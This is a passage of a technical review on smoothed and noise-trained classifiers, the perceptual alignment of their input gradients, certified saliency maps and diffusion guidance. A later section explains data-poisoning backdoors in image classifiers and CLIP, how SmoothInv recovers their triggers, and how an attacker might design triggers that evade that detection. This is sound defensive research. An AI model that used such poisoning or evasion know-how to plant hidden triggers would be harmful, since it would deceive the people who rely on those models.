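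The average of the squared gradients equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance. VarGrad keeps only the variance and does well on this test, while plain SmoothGrad keeps only the average and does badly. The fluctuations that SmoothGrad removes were therefore more useful than the average for finding important pixels. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) makes a related conjecture, that reasonable explanations are associated with the higher derivatives of the score. Neither the averaged squares nor the variance is the gradient of a smoothed score, and VarGrad is blank for a linear classifier because the gradient is constant. Ranking pixels well and finding a good direction for changing an image are evidently different goals, so SmoothGrad's poor result here is weak evidence against following the averaged gradient.

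### Certifying the map instead of the classifier

Small changes to an image can alter its saliency map while the prediction stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, use smoothing to guarantee parts of the map. They turn any saliency method into a yes-or-no labelling by marking the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. They then compute this labelling for 100 noisy copies of the image and certify a pixel if it gets the same label with a probability above a threshold τ. Otherwise they abstain on that pixel. A certified label cannot change for any change to the image shorter than

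R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With the default settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that covers a change of about 25 brightness levels in a single pixel value, or less than a tenth of a level in every value at once. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Earlier certificates for explanations gave one number per image, such as the minimum overlap between the most important pixels of two maps.

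They applied this to 12 methods, five ImageNet classifiers and 100 images. When the methods produced maps directly over the input pixels, almost none of the raw gradient's pixels could be certified, which fits Smilkov and colleagues' picture of derivatives that fluctuate over small distances. RISE had the most certified pixels. It averages results over thousands of random masks of the image, which is already a kind of smoothing. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers by fixed rules, had the second most. Both methods also did well at locating the right photograph in a two-by-two grid of different classes, and removing their certified pixels lowered the classifier's confidence fastest.

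At the stricter threshold of τ = 0.95, no method certified any pixels. Even 100 matching labels would not be enough, since a pixel with a true agreement rate of 95% would produce them 0.6% of the time, which is above the permitted error of 0.1%. Using more noisy copies would fix this but require more computation.

The certificate covers the stability of the map, not its quality. When Anani and colleagues took raw gradients at the last layer of the convolutional networks and enlarged them to the size of the image, they certified more pixels than with almost any other method. But these maps were nearly constant grids and located the right photograph no better than chance. The classifier is unchanged, so it still predicts from one clean image with no certified radius, and a small adversarial change can still flip its predictions. The smoothed object is a set of labels computed from the gradient,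 not a class score, so a certified map gives no direction in which to move the image.

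## Measuring alignment in noise-trained CIFAR-10 models

The evidence so far that noise training aligns gradients comes from people looking at pictures. To quantify the effect, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 at settings that ranged from almost no robustness to far too much, with ten random seeds. They measured how closely each network's input gradients resembled a diffusion model's estimate of what makes a photograph more realistic. Alignment rose as the training noise increased to a moderate level, then fell.

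### Noise training under another name

The study compared four training methods. In the table, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and E is the average over Gaussian noise δ.

| Method, as Srinivas and colleagues name it | Loss for a photograph x with label y | What controls the robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm regularization | ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇f(x)‖² | the weight λ |
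| Smoothness penalty | ℓ(f(x), y) + λE‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² | the weight λ, at a fixed noise level |
| Randomized smoothing | E ℓ(f(x + δ), y) | the noise level σ |
| Adversarial training | ℓ(f(x′), y), where x′ is the image PGD finds near x | the radius of the PGD search |

The paper uses "randomized smoothing" to mean noise training. The network learns from noisy photographs, but the loss contains no average of its outputs. The supplement says the gradients were taken before the softmax and doesn't mention averaging over noisy copies. By that description, the paper measured the base classifier's own gradient at a clean photograph.

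The result therefore provides evidence about noise training but little about smoothing itself. It also supplies the measurement missing from the 2019 experiment, in which Kaur and colleagues always added noise to the image before differentiating. If these networks' gradients are aligned, alignment doesn't require averaging at test time, at least when it is judged by how a single gradient looks.

### Comparing a gradient with a diffusion model

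The ideal reference would be the gradient of the Bayes classifier, which gives the true probability of every class for every image. Nobody has that classifier, so Srinivas and colleagues used the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of photographs. This gradient points in the direction of pixel change that increases p(x) fastest. Researchers call it the score, but "density gradient" avoids confusion with a classifier's scores.

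A diffusion model supplies an estimate. If D(x, s) is the model's denoised version of x, assuming noise of standard deviation s, then

∇ log p(x) ≈ (D(x, s) − x)/s²,

where p is strictly the density of photographs with that much noise added. For CIFAR-10 they used s = 0.5, which they picked because it gave the best-looking density gradients, before they ran any comparison with classifiers.

To compare the two gradients, they used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which runs both images through AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and compares the activations inside it. LPIPS is a distance, so they plotted one minus its value, and higher means more alike. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgments of similarity, although people don't usually judge gradient maps.

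#### Problems with the reference

Bayes' rule shows how the density gradient differs from the gradient of an ideal classifier:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x).

Suppose photographs of dogs and cats both tend to have a lawn in the background. Making the lawn more realistic raises p(x|dog) and p(x) by the same factor, so the change cancels. The ideal classifier's gradient therefore ignores the lawn, while the density gradient includes it. As a result, even an ideal classifier would not get a perfect alignment score, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the density gradient is only a proxy.

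The denoiser's output may also favour maps with outlines. If D processes a clean photograph as though it were noisy, it will smooth away some real detail, and D(x, s) − x will contain that detail, much of it at edges. The sanity checks on saliency maps showed that edges can appear in a gradient map for reasons that have little to do with what a network has learned.

The choice of classifier gradient is a more serious problem. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the sum with an unconditional diffusion model, which ignores class. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the sum of the logits is the one part of them that has no effect on the network's predictions, and training on the cross-entropy loss doesn't directly constrain it.

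The justification for summing the logit gradients treats the classifier as a density model, in which e raised to a class's logit is the unnormalized joint density of the image and that class. In such a model, however, the gradient of log p(x) is the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities. If a network assigns 99% probability to "frog", this average is almost exactly the gradient of the frog logit, whereas the plain sum weights all ten classes equally.

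Srinivas and colleagues also ran the comparison with the logit gradient of the predicted class and a class-conditional diffusion model. The curves were qualitatively similar, which makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of summing. However, a single logit still contains the component shared by all the logits. The gradient of the log-probability removes that component, and using it would have tied the measurement to the classifier's predictions.

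### Sensitivity on and off the data manifold

Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible images. A common idealization is that photographs lie on a thin curved surface called the data manifold. From any photograph, some directions run along this surface to other realistic images, such as the same face turned slightly. These directions form the tangent space, and the rest lead off the manifold.

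To estimate the tangent space, Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here to 128 numbers, and then reconstructs it. Changing each number slightly moves the reconstruction in one direction, which gives 128 directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. They projected a random noise vector onto either the space these directions span or the space perpendicular to it, added the result to the image, and measured how much the class probabilities changed. A larger change means lower robustness.

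These two sensitivities carry information about the gradient. For a tiny perturbation u, a class's probability changes by ∇f·u. Let u_off be the part of u that points off the manifold, and ∇f_off the corresponding part of the gradient. Then, as the noise shrinks to zero,

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] → ‖∇f_off‖²/‖∇f‖².

Srinivas and colleagues present a theorem that a model is robust off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. The proof is a first-order approximation, in which these are the same property in different terms, so it can't explain why training would produce either. It also covers only very small noise. For larger noise the curvature of the manifold matters, and Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the relation to hold approximately.

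In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt and colleagues found that people tend to see explanations as more perceptually aligned the closer the explanations lie to the tangent space.

A network can be "relatively off-manifold robust" on the plot even when most of its gradient lies off the manifold, because the curves use perturbations of a fixed length. A gradient that points in a random direction has about 96% of its squared length off the manifold, since 2,944 of the 3,072 dimensions are off it. A network with such a gradient is equally sensitive to on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length, so the gradient is still 96% off the manifold where the two curves cross. For half of the squared length to lie along the manifold, the on-manifold sensitivity has to be √(2,944/128), or about 4.8, times the off-manifold sensitivity.

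### Alignment peaks at moderate noise

At the lowest noise levels, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As the training noise increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, so off-manifold sensitivity eventually became the lower of the two. At still higher noise, on-manifold sensitivity also began to fall, and accuracy dropped steeply. The similarity between the networks' gradients and the diffusion model's density gradient rose gradually to a maximum at an intermediate noise level, then declined. The gradient-norm penalty and adversarial training gave curves of the same shape.

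Srinivas and colleagues divide these curves into three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high, slowly falling | roughly constant | high | noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | below the on-manifold level | roughly constant | still high | closest to the density gradient |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | drops sharply | less aligned again |

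They illustrate the regimes with gradients from individual networks. For the noise-trained networks, the gradients in the middle rows resemble the density gradient, while those in the rows at both ends do not. This rules out the simple claim that more robustness always means better-aligned gradients. They conclude that researchers should not make a model more robust than the Bayes classifier. If an image of a frog is changed halfway into a ship, the prediction should change, and robustness that prevents this is undesirable.

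It is harder to say where the 2019 networks fall, because the peak for noise training comes from CIFAR-10 alone. On ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues tested only adversarially trained networks, and they saw the decline only on a version shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, for which they trained excessively robust models themselves. Noise levels also don't carry over between image sizes. One pixel of a 32-by-32 photograph corresponds to a block of 49 pixels at 224 by 224, and averaging over that block divides σ by seven. Noise with σ = 1.0 on the larger photograph is therefore comparable to σ = 0.14 on the smaller one, although telling ImageNet's thousand classes apart also requires finer detail.

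The two studies also found different trends. The 2019 images became more coherent up to σ = 1.0, by which point the classifier had lost about a third of its accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 a steep loss of accuracy went with worse alignment. Differences in image size and in what the studies examined may each account for this. Srinivas and colleagues compared single gradients at real photographs and never followed them to generate an image. A gradient that gives only a coarse outline could score poorly on LPIPS and still be good for building one large object over 300 steps.

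### Why training would start off the manifold

Penalties on sensitivity treat all directions alike, yet the networks lose their off-manifold sensitivity first. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this happens because of the cross-entropy term in the loss. To keep cross-entropy low, the network must respond to changes along the manifold, such as those that turn a frog into a ship, so this term counteracts the penalty in those directions. There are no training photographs off the manifold, so the penalty can reduce sensitivity there without raising the cross-entropy. Only a strong penalty also reduces on-manifold sensitivity, which raises the training loss and lowers accuracy, as the experiments found. Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect. Their argument is also exact only if the whole image is relevant to the label, because the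 Bayes classifier's gradient lies along what they call the signal manifold, which excludes irrelevant parts such as backgrounds.

They tested the last point on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a letter "A", which was placed above or below the digit at random and was unrelated to the label. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared the effects. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. They didn't run this test on a noise-trained network.

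The argument requires only that training favor short gradients, so it applies even when training includes no noise or attacks. The gradient-norm penalty favors short gradients directly. Earlier research found that it gives only limited robustness, but *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that with smooth activation functions it reaches more than 90% of state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet.

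### Two features, one faint and one visible

A linear classifier shows how noise training turns a gradient. Suppose that two classes have Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Adding noise of level σ leaves the means alone and changes the covariance to Σ + σ²I. The log-odds between the classes are the difference between two Gaussian log-densities, in which the quadratic terms cancel, leaving

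2μᵀ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹x.

The best classifier for noisy data therefore has weights proportional to (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ, and its input gradient points in the same direction.

Now suppose there are only two features, with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances 1 and 0.001. The class means differ by 2 in the first feature, but that feature varies a lot within each class. They differ by only 0.2 in the second, but its standard deviation is 0.03, so it separates the classes almost perfectly. Ordinary networks are often thought to rely on faint patterns in this way. The table gives the weights for several levels of training noise. All testing is on clean data.

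| Training noise σ | Weights (visible, faint) | Share of the gradient's squared length on the visible feature | Accuracy on clean data | Distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 100) | 0.01% | 99.95% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 9.1) | 1% | 96.7% | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | (0.94, 1.6) | 26% | 87.8% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.40) | 80% | 85.3% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | (0.50, 0.10) | 96% | 84.6% | 1.00 |

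At σ = 0.5, the noise is much larger than the 0.2 difference between the class means in the second feature, so that feature is nearly useless on noisy data. A classifier that kept the weights (1, 100) would classify only 59% of noisy examples correctly, compared with 82% for the retrained one. Training shifts the weight to the feature that remains useful under noise, so the gradient shifts from the faint feature to the visible one. After retraining, an attacker who starts at a class mean has to move more than eight times as far to cross the boundary, but accuracy on clean data falls by almost 15 percentage points.

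The weights change direction only during training. Averaging a linear classifier over noise doesn't change its gradient, so smoothing the original classifier at test time would leave the weights at (1, 100).

If the features are uncorrelated, noise training multiplies the weight of a feature with variance v by v/(v + σ²). At σ = 0.5 the factor is 0.8 for the visible feature and 0.004 for the faint one. Photographs vary far more in coarse patterns, such as overall brightness or large shapes, than in differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise training would therefore suppress the fine patterns first, and a gradient without them looks less like static.

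The changes in the example also occur in the same order as in the CIFAR-10 networks. The data vary so little in the second feature that its axis is almost perpendicular to the manifold. As σ goes from 0 to 0.5, the weight on that axis falls by a factor of 250, while the weight along the manifold falls by a fifth. The two weights are equal at about σ = 0.33. The weight along the manifold does not halve until σ = 1.

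The weights may also explain why alignment declines. As σ grows, their direction approaches μ, the difference between the class averages. For real photographs, the average frog minus the average ship is a coloured smudge that few people would recognise as a frog. Deep networks trained on very noisy images might drift the same way, since little besides the broad layout of colour survives the noise. However, the example doesn't reproduce the steep loss of accuracy, because its visible feature is good enough to keep the classifier near 84% at any noise level.

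A large feature isn't necessarily meaningful. For example, the blue sky that the horse-and-zebra network used to recognize horses would also survive the noise.

### A gradient-alignment term in the noise-training loss

Pang, Lin and colleagues approached noise training from the loss function, in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Let L(σ²) be the average cross-entropy loss on images with noise of variance σ², let q(y|x) be the network's probability for the correct class, and let p_σ(x|y) be the density of noisy images of class y. They proved that, for any fixed network weights,

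dL/dσ² = ½ E[∇ log q(y|x) · ∇ log p_σ(x|y)].

The proof uses the heat equation, which says that adding Gaussian noise changes a density at a rate equal to half the sum of its second derivatives over all pixels. Substituting this rate into the derivative of the loss and integrating by parts moves one derivative from the density to the network, which gives the dot product.

For a small variance, the noise-training loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus σ² times this term. Minimizing it pushes the network's gradient to align with −∇ log p(x|y), the direction opposite the density gradient. Pang and colleagues count this alignment as evidence that robust learning has something in common with training a generator.

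Because of its sign, the term does not easily explain the CIFAR-10 measurements, in which the classifier's gradients came to resemble the density gradient itself. A reversed gradient has the same outlines, so it might look similar to a viewer, but following it would lead away from realistic images.

The linear case shows what the term does. Undoing the integration by parts turns it into −½E[Δ log q(y|x)], where Δ adds up the second derivatives over the pixels. For a two-class linear classifier with log-odds w·x, it works out to

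½‖w‖² E[q(1 − q)].

This can't be negative, so on average the classifier's gradient always points partly along the density gradient. The term can shrink if the weights get shorter or the predictions become more certain, and neither requires the gradient to turn towards anything that looks like an object. In effect, the term penalizes long gradients, most strongly where the classifier is unsure. In the two-feature example, the gradient turned because the classification loss counteracted this penalty much more for the useful visible feature than for the faint one. Srinivas and colleagues give a similar explanation.

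Pang and colleagues acknowledge that perfect alignment is impossible. The class probabilities add up to one, so their gradients must add up to zero, but the density gradients of the classes need not. The expansion also holds only for small noise. In the two-feature example, it stops being accurate once σ² approaches 0.001, the variance of the faint feature (σ of about 0.03). The gradient pictures in their paper come from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so they don't test the theorem about noise training.

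The term that noise training adds to the ordinary loss could be strengthened without adding more noise. Subtracting a fraction γ of the ordinary loss from the noise-training loss, and dividing by 1 − γ, multiplies the term by 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 makes it ten times as strong at the same σ. A similar combination reverses its sign. Training one network with the strengthened term and another with the reversed term, then comparing their gradients, would show whether the term has any visible effect.

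Pang and colleagues favour training over averaging as the explanation for the aligned gradients, because the 2019 pictures were recognisable even with one noisy copy per step. The CIFAR-10 measurements support this view more directly, since Srinivas and colleagues do not mention adding noise when they take the gradient.

### Measurements of the averaged gradient

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) measured averaged gradients for ResNet-50s with randomized smoothing at several noise levels. It compared the SmoothGrad map at an image with the map at an adversarial example made from that image, used as a stand-in for a point on the decision boundary. The attack drew 50 noise vectors in advance and averaged the gradients of the 50 noisy copies at each PGD step. It stopped once fewer than 10% of the copies kept their original label. The two maps were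 more alike on the smoothed models.

This suggests that the gradient of a smoothed classifier points fairly directly towards the boundary. The result does not measure perceptual alignment, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere and would get a perfect score even if its weights were random noise. Likewise, the 2025 certificates of Anani and colleagues cover the stability of a saliency map, not its perceptual alignment.

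## Recovering hidden triggers from backdoored classifiers

A backdoored classifier works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an image, and then it returns a label the attacker chose, whatever else the image shows. The attacker typically adds the trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images, which teaches the network to associate it with the target class. Accuracy on clean images barely changes, so ordinary testing won't expose the backdoor. A defender who can reconstruct the trigger learns that the backdoor exists, which class it leads to and what pattern to look for in incoming images.

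Backdoors are also a good test of smoothed gradients because a trigger is a specific pattern, often in a specific place, while nobody can say exactly what a gradient for "terrier" should look like. The backdoored networks are ordinary ones trained without noise, and Kaur and colleagues never followed the averaged gradient of such a network.

### From one clean image to a trigger

Methods for reconstructing a trigger usually search for a small patch that flips a whole set of clean images to the target class. They also have to choose which pixels the patch covers, which makes the optimization unstable, and they need a carefully tuned penalty to keep the patch small. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) proposes SmoothInv, which starts from a single clean image and doesn't need to choose the pixels or tune a penalty.

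SmoothInv recovers a trigger by using the backdoored classifier's gradients to generate an image of the target class. The classifier treats images with the trigger as members of that class, so the generated image should contain the trigger. An ordinary image generator couldn't do this because it wasn't trained on the poisoned images. The backdoored network's own gradients tend to produce noise, so SmoothInv smooths the network first.

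The method adds a perturbation p, which starts at zero, to the clean image x. Each step adds 40 fresh noise vectors δᵢ to separate copies of x + p, runs the copies through the network F and averages the probabilities:

G(x + p) = (1/40) Σ F(T(x + p + δᵢ)).

T is either a diffusion model that removes the noise in one step, as in denoised smoothing, or the identity. SmoothInv then backpropagates −log G for the suspected class and makes a PGD update of length ε/20, limiting the perturbation p to length ε. It repeats this for 400 steps, so p can reach its maximum length after 20 steps, and the remaining 380 can redistribute the change among the pixels.

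This objective is cross-entropy with the plug-in estimator, not the average logit that Kaur and colleagues preferred. The Lipschitz bound therefore applies to the quantity that PGD increases.

If the defender doesn't know the target class, SmoothInv produces a perturbation for every class and adds each one to other clean images. In all four models that Sun and Kolter tested, this identified the right class, because perturbations for the true target class also changed the classifier's predictions on those images, while perturbations for normal classes rarely did. With the denoiser and ten noisy copies per step, which they found usually sufficient, synthesizing one image took about 340 seconds on one graphics card, so checking a thousand classes would take about four days. SmoothInv needs only a single image to synthesize a perturbation, but this check needs several clean images.

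### How well the recovered patterns work

Sun and Kolter took one backdoored network from TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and backdoored classifiers, and trained three others with published attack code. The success rates below are the percentage of clean images that the original, unsmoothed network assigns to the target class after the pattern is added. Rates for recovered patterns are averages over ten starting images.

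| | Polygon (TrojAI) | Square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11, 38 classes | AlexNet, 2 classes | ResNet-18, 1,000 classes | ResNet-18, 1,000 classes |
| Pixels in the trigger | 1,126 | 900 | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of the change it makes | 47.5 | 25.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| True trigger | 100% | 54.0% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Best of three earlier methods, given one image | 28.4% | 24.0% | 30.8% | 43.2% |
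| PGD on the unsmoothed network | 36.0% | 54.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| SmoothInv with the denoiser | 72.0% | 83.2% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| SmoothInv without the denoiser | 88.0% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Smoothing helped on every model, and the version without a denoiser did best on all four, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Sun and Kolter ran each starting image at four noise levels (σ of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) and two budgets (ε of 5 and 10), and kept the pattern with the highest success rate. The unsmoothed network has no noise level to vary, so they could try at most two settings on it. The extra settings could explain part of the gap on the two small triggers, where the unsmoothed network already reached 84%, but probably not the jump from 36% to 88% on the polygon.

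#### Resemblance to the true trigger

Sun and Kolter judged resemblance by eye. In the nine-pixel and one-pixel models, the attacker always puts the trigger in the top left corner. The recovered pattern appeared there as bright pixels that contrast sharply with their neighbours, though it wasn't an exact copy. In the polygon model, a patch of green pixels formed on the foreground object, where the polygon had been during training. In the square model, isolated red, green and blue spots appeared in varying positions. The square contains all three colours, and its position also varied in training.

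The perturbation's norm was limited to 10, so it could not fully reproduce the two large triggers, the polygon and the square, which change an image by 47.5 and 25.1 on average. The spots recovered from the square model still flipped its prediction on 88% of images, compared with 54% for the square itself. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a pattern resembles the trigger.

The method also worked from unpromising starting images. On the nine-pixel model, two photographs with busy top left corners gave patterns with success rates of 82% and 75%, and all-white and all-black images both gave 100%. The pattern always appeared in the top left. A blank image has no edges or objects, so the pattern's position must come from the network. This rules out the problem that the sanity checks found in saliency maps, where a sharp outline may come from the photograph.

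Sun and Kolter also backdoored CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can serve as a classifier, using a 16-by-16 black-and-white grid as the trigger. The patterns they recovered without a denoiser changed CLIP's predictions on 73% of images at ε = 5 and 94% at ε = 10.

### Why plain smoothing failed in 2020

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) compared images made by following the gradients of three versions of a backdoored two-class ImageNet classifier with a 30-by-30 trigger. The unsmoothed classifier gave vague traces of the trigger, and smoothing it without a denoiser gave no obvious pattern. Smoothing it with a denoiser gave cleaner images with distinct patches of colour, and they concluded that the denoiser was necessary to recover the trigger.

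The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because the 2020 study judged pictures, while the 2023 success rates measure the effect on the classifier. When Sun and Kolter compared pictures, they also found advantages to the denoiser. On the square model, also a two-class network with a 30-by-30 trigger, the method tended to produce vague artefacts without a denoiser and more distinct patterns with one. On the polygon model, the pattern appeared on the foreground object more often with the denoiser. They saw no difference on the two small triggers.

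The settings also differed:

| | 2020 comparison | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 1.0 | best of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Noisy copies per step | 16 | 40 |
| Budget ε | 20 | 5 or 10 |
| Steps | 100 | 400 |
| Total path, as a multiple of ε | 2 | 20 |
| Direction | away from the correct class | towards the target class |
| Denoiser, where used | convolutional network (DnCNN) | diffusion model |

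The noise level is the most likely cause. Sun and colleagues chose σ = 1.0 because Kaur and colleagues had obtained their best pictures with large noise, but Kaur and colleagues had trained their networks at the same noise level they used for smoothing. At σ = 1.0, the inputs to an ordinary network are mostly noise. The shorter path may also have mattered, since it left PGD little room to concentrate the change on a few pixels after reaching the edge of the ball. The choice between lowering one class's average probability and raising the other's can't explain the difference. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one on every noisy copy, so lowering one average raises the other by the same amount. Both objectives then have gradients in the same direction, and PGD with fixed-length steps takes the same path.

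No experiment varied these settings one at a time. Running the 2020 classifier at σ = 0.12 without a denoiser and inspecting the images would directly test the effect of the noise level.

#### The trigger has to survive the noise

Sun and Kolter suspected that the smoothed classifier needs to be robust only on images that contain the trigger, so it wouldn't matter if the noise made it fail on clean ones. The table shows their measurements for the smoothed classifiers. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then the success rate of the true trigger, both in percent.

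| Model | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pixels, no denoiser | 33 / 100 | 3 / 95 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 5 |
| Nine pixels, denoiser | 66 / 99 | 63 / 88 | 58 / 2 | 47 / 0 |
| One pixel, no denoiser | 30 / 90 | 2 / 88 | 0.1 / 82 | 0.1 / 97 |
| One pixel, denoiser | 66 / 59 | 62 / 22 | 57 / 4 | 48 / 0 |
| Square, no denoiser | 2 / 70 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Square, denoiser | 90 / 64 | 92 / 58 | 98 / 64 | 96 / 48 |
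| Polygon, no denoiser | 100 / 100 | 80 / 40 | 20 / 40 | 0 / 20 |
| Polygon, denoiser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 40 |

The nine-pixel model supports the explanation best. Without a denoiser at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier gets only 3% of clean images right but still assigns 95% of triggered images to the target class. The denoiser helps preserve the features that identify natural objects and keeps clean accuracy high, but at σ = 0.5 it nearly eliminates the trigger's effect, presumably because it removes a few stray bright pixels as noise.

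Some of the other high success rates are weak evidence about the trigger's effect. The one-pixel trigger changes an image by about 1.0 on average. By the Lipschitz bound, a change of that length at σ = 1.0 can raise a class's smoothed probability from 1% to about 10% at most, yet the table gives a success rate of 97%. The clean accuracy of 0.1% is also what a classifier would score if it gave every image the same label, assuming a thousand equally common classes. The most likely explanation is that the noise itself sets off the backdoor, and that the smoothed classifier returns the target class with or without the trigger. The square model may be similar. With two labels, an accuracy of 0% means that every clean image got the wrong one. If the images came from the class the trigger is supposed to flip, the wrong label was the target. Sun and Kolter don't report how often clean images with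 added noise receive the target label, which would settle the question.

The polygon model fits the explanation badly. At σ = 0.25, the denoiser preserved the trigger's effect far better, but the patterns recovered without the denoiser worked better across the eight settings (88% against 72%). But the polygon row uses only five clean images, so a single image changes a rate by 20 points.

### Triggers designed to evade smoothing

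An attacker who knows about SmoothInv could try to design a trigger that disappears under noise. Sun and Kolter tested two such attempts. In the first, the trigger was a 10-by-10 patch of Gaussian noise, which worked on every image when unmodified. Passing noisy copies through the denoiser reduced its success rate to zero even at σ = 0.12, so a defender who relied only on denoised smoothing would have missed this backdoor. Without the denoiser, the trigger remained effective, and SmoothInv recovered a dense colourful pattern in the top left region. The recovered patterns flipped the classifier's prediction on 65% of images at ε = 10 and 91% at ε = 20, a larger budget than in the main experiments.

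In the second attempt, the attacker trained the network to return the target class for triggered images but the correct class for noisy copies of the same images. On the nine-pixel model, this cut the trigger's success from 95% to 60% at σ = 0.25 and from 99% to 93% on the unsmoothed network. SmoothInv still recovered patterns that flipped 89% of images. On the one-pixel model, the change mostly hurt the attacker, cutting the trigger's success on the unsmoothed network from 80% to 46%. Sun and Kolter don't report recovering anything from that model.

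These tests cover only patches. SmoothInv doesn't work on backdoors that warp the image, apply a photo filter or add a faint perturbation adapted to each image, which Sun and Kolter list as a major limitation. They think the cause is the limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, which suits a patch that changes a few pixels a lot. A filter changes nearly every pixel, so even a mild one can exceed a limit of 10. For such triggers, they suggest using PGD to search over the settings of a transformation instead of pixel values.

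### A planted pattern instead of a class

The patterns look like the trigger rather than the target class, even though adding the class's natural features would also raise its score. Changing a single pixel by a length of 1.0 flips the prediction of the one-pixel model on 80% of images, whereas the 2019 pictures of ordinary ImageNet classes used a budget of 40. With a budget of 5 or 10, PGD finds the pattern that raises the score most per unit of length, which in a backdoored network is the attacker's trigger.

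Smoothed gradients show what the classifier responds to under noise. The gradient looks like a terrier if the network has learned terriers from noisy photographs, but it shows only a bright corner pixel if the network has learned to associate that pixel with a class. A viewer could not name the class from the pixel alone, so such a gradient is informative about the classifier without being perceptually aligned with the class in the generative sense.

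The result also weakens the link between alignment and robustness. Sun and Kolter call robustness a necessary condition for aligned gradients and use smoothing to provide it. Yet in the version that worked best, three of the four smoothed networks misclassified most clean images at every noise level tested, and the fourth, the polygon model, did so at σ = 0.5 and above. The networks' response to the trigger, however, remained stable under noise.

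This only partly fills the gap left by Kaur and colleagues. It shows that following the averaged gradient of an ordinary network can bring out a high-contrast planted pattern, but not that the same procedure would produce a natural object. The sharp drop in clean accuracy suggests that it would do so poorly.

### Smoothed classifiers that steer image generators

Since 2024, researchers have mostly used smoothed classifiers to guide diffusion models. In classifier guidance, each denoising step also moves the image slightly along the gradient of a class's log-probability, so that the final image belongs to that class. The intermediate images are noisy, so the standard method trains a classifier on noisy images. An ordinary classifier would avoid that extra training, but its gradients are unreliable on such images.

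Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, compared the gradients without any diffusion model. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch" with each of four classifiers:

- An ordinary ResNet-50 gave nothing recognizable.
- A noise-trained classifier, which also receives the noise level as an input, gave pictures that resembled the class. The assumed noise level fell from high to low over the run.
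- An adversarially trained classifier gave markedly more vivid pictures.
- The same ordinary ResNet-50, with its gradient averaged over ten random shifts, resizings, colour changes and cut-outs of the image, gave the colour and shape of the object.

The noise-trained result is the most relevant to the 2019 experiment. Shen and colleagues do not describe averaging over noisy copies for that classifier, so noise training alone seems to be enough to generate recognizable images of a class. But the evidence is two classes judged by eye, and the falling noise level may have helped by settling the large shapes first.

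Shen and colleagues explain the difference with the Lipschitz bound that Salman and colleagues proved for smoothed classifiers. But that bound applies to a classifier averaged over noise, and Shen and colleagues tested one that was only trained with noise. The bound also doesn't determine what a gradient looks like. Their reason for not averaging the ordinary network over Gaussian noise is more convincing. They argue that images have so many dimensions that a good estimate of the average would take an impractical number of noisy copies, while shifts and colour changes vary the image in far fewer ways.

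Shen and colleagues didn't include Gaussian averaging among the four classifiers, but one of the guidance methods they compared is similar. It averages over ten copies of the estimated clean image with Gaussian noise added. On ImageNet with text prompts, its images matched the prompts less well than those of two methods without such averaging (24.3 against 25.7 and 25.9). Their own method, which uses the ten transformations and an adaptive step size, scored 27.7. This is only weak evidence against Gaussian averaging because the methods differ in other ways, including whether they repeat steps with fresh noise.

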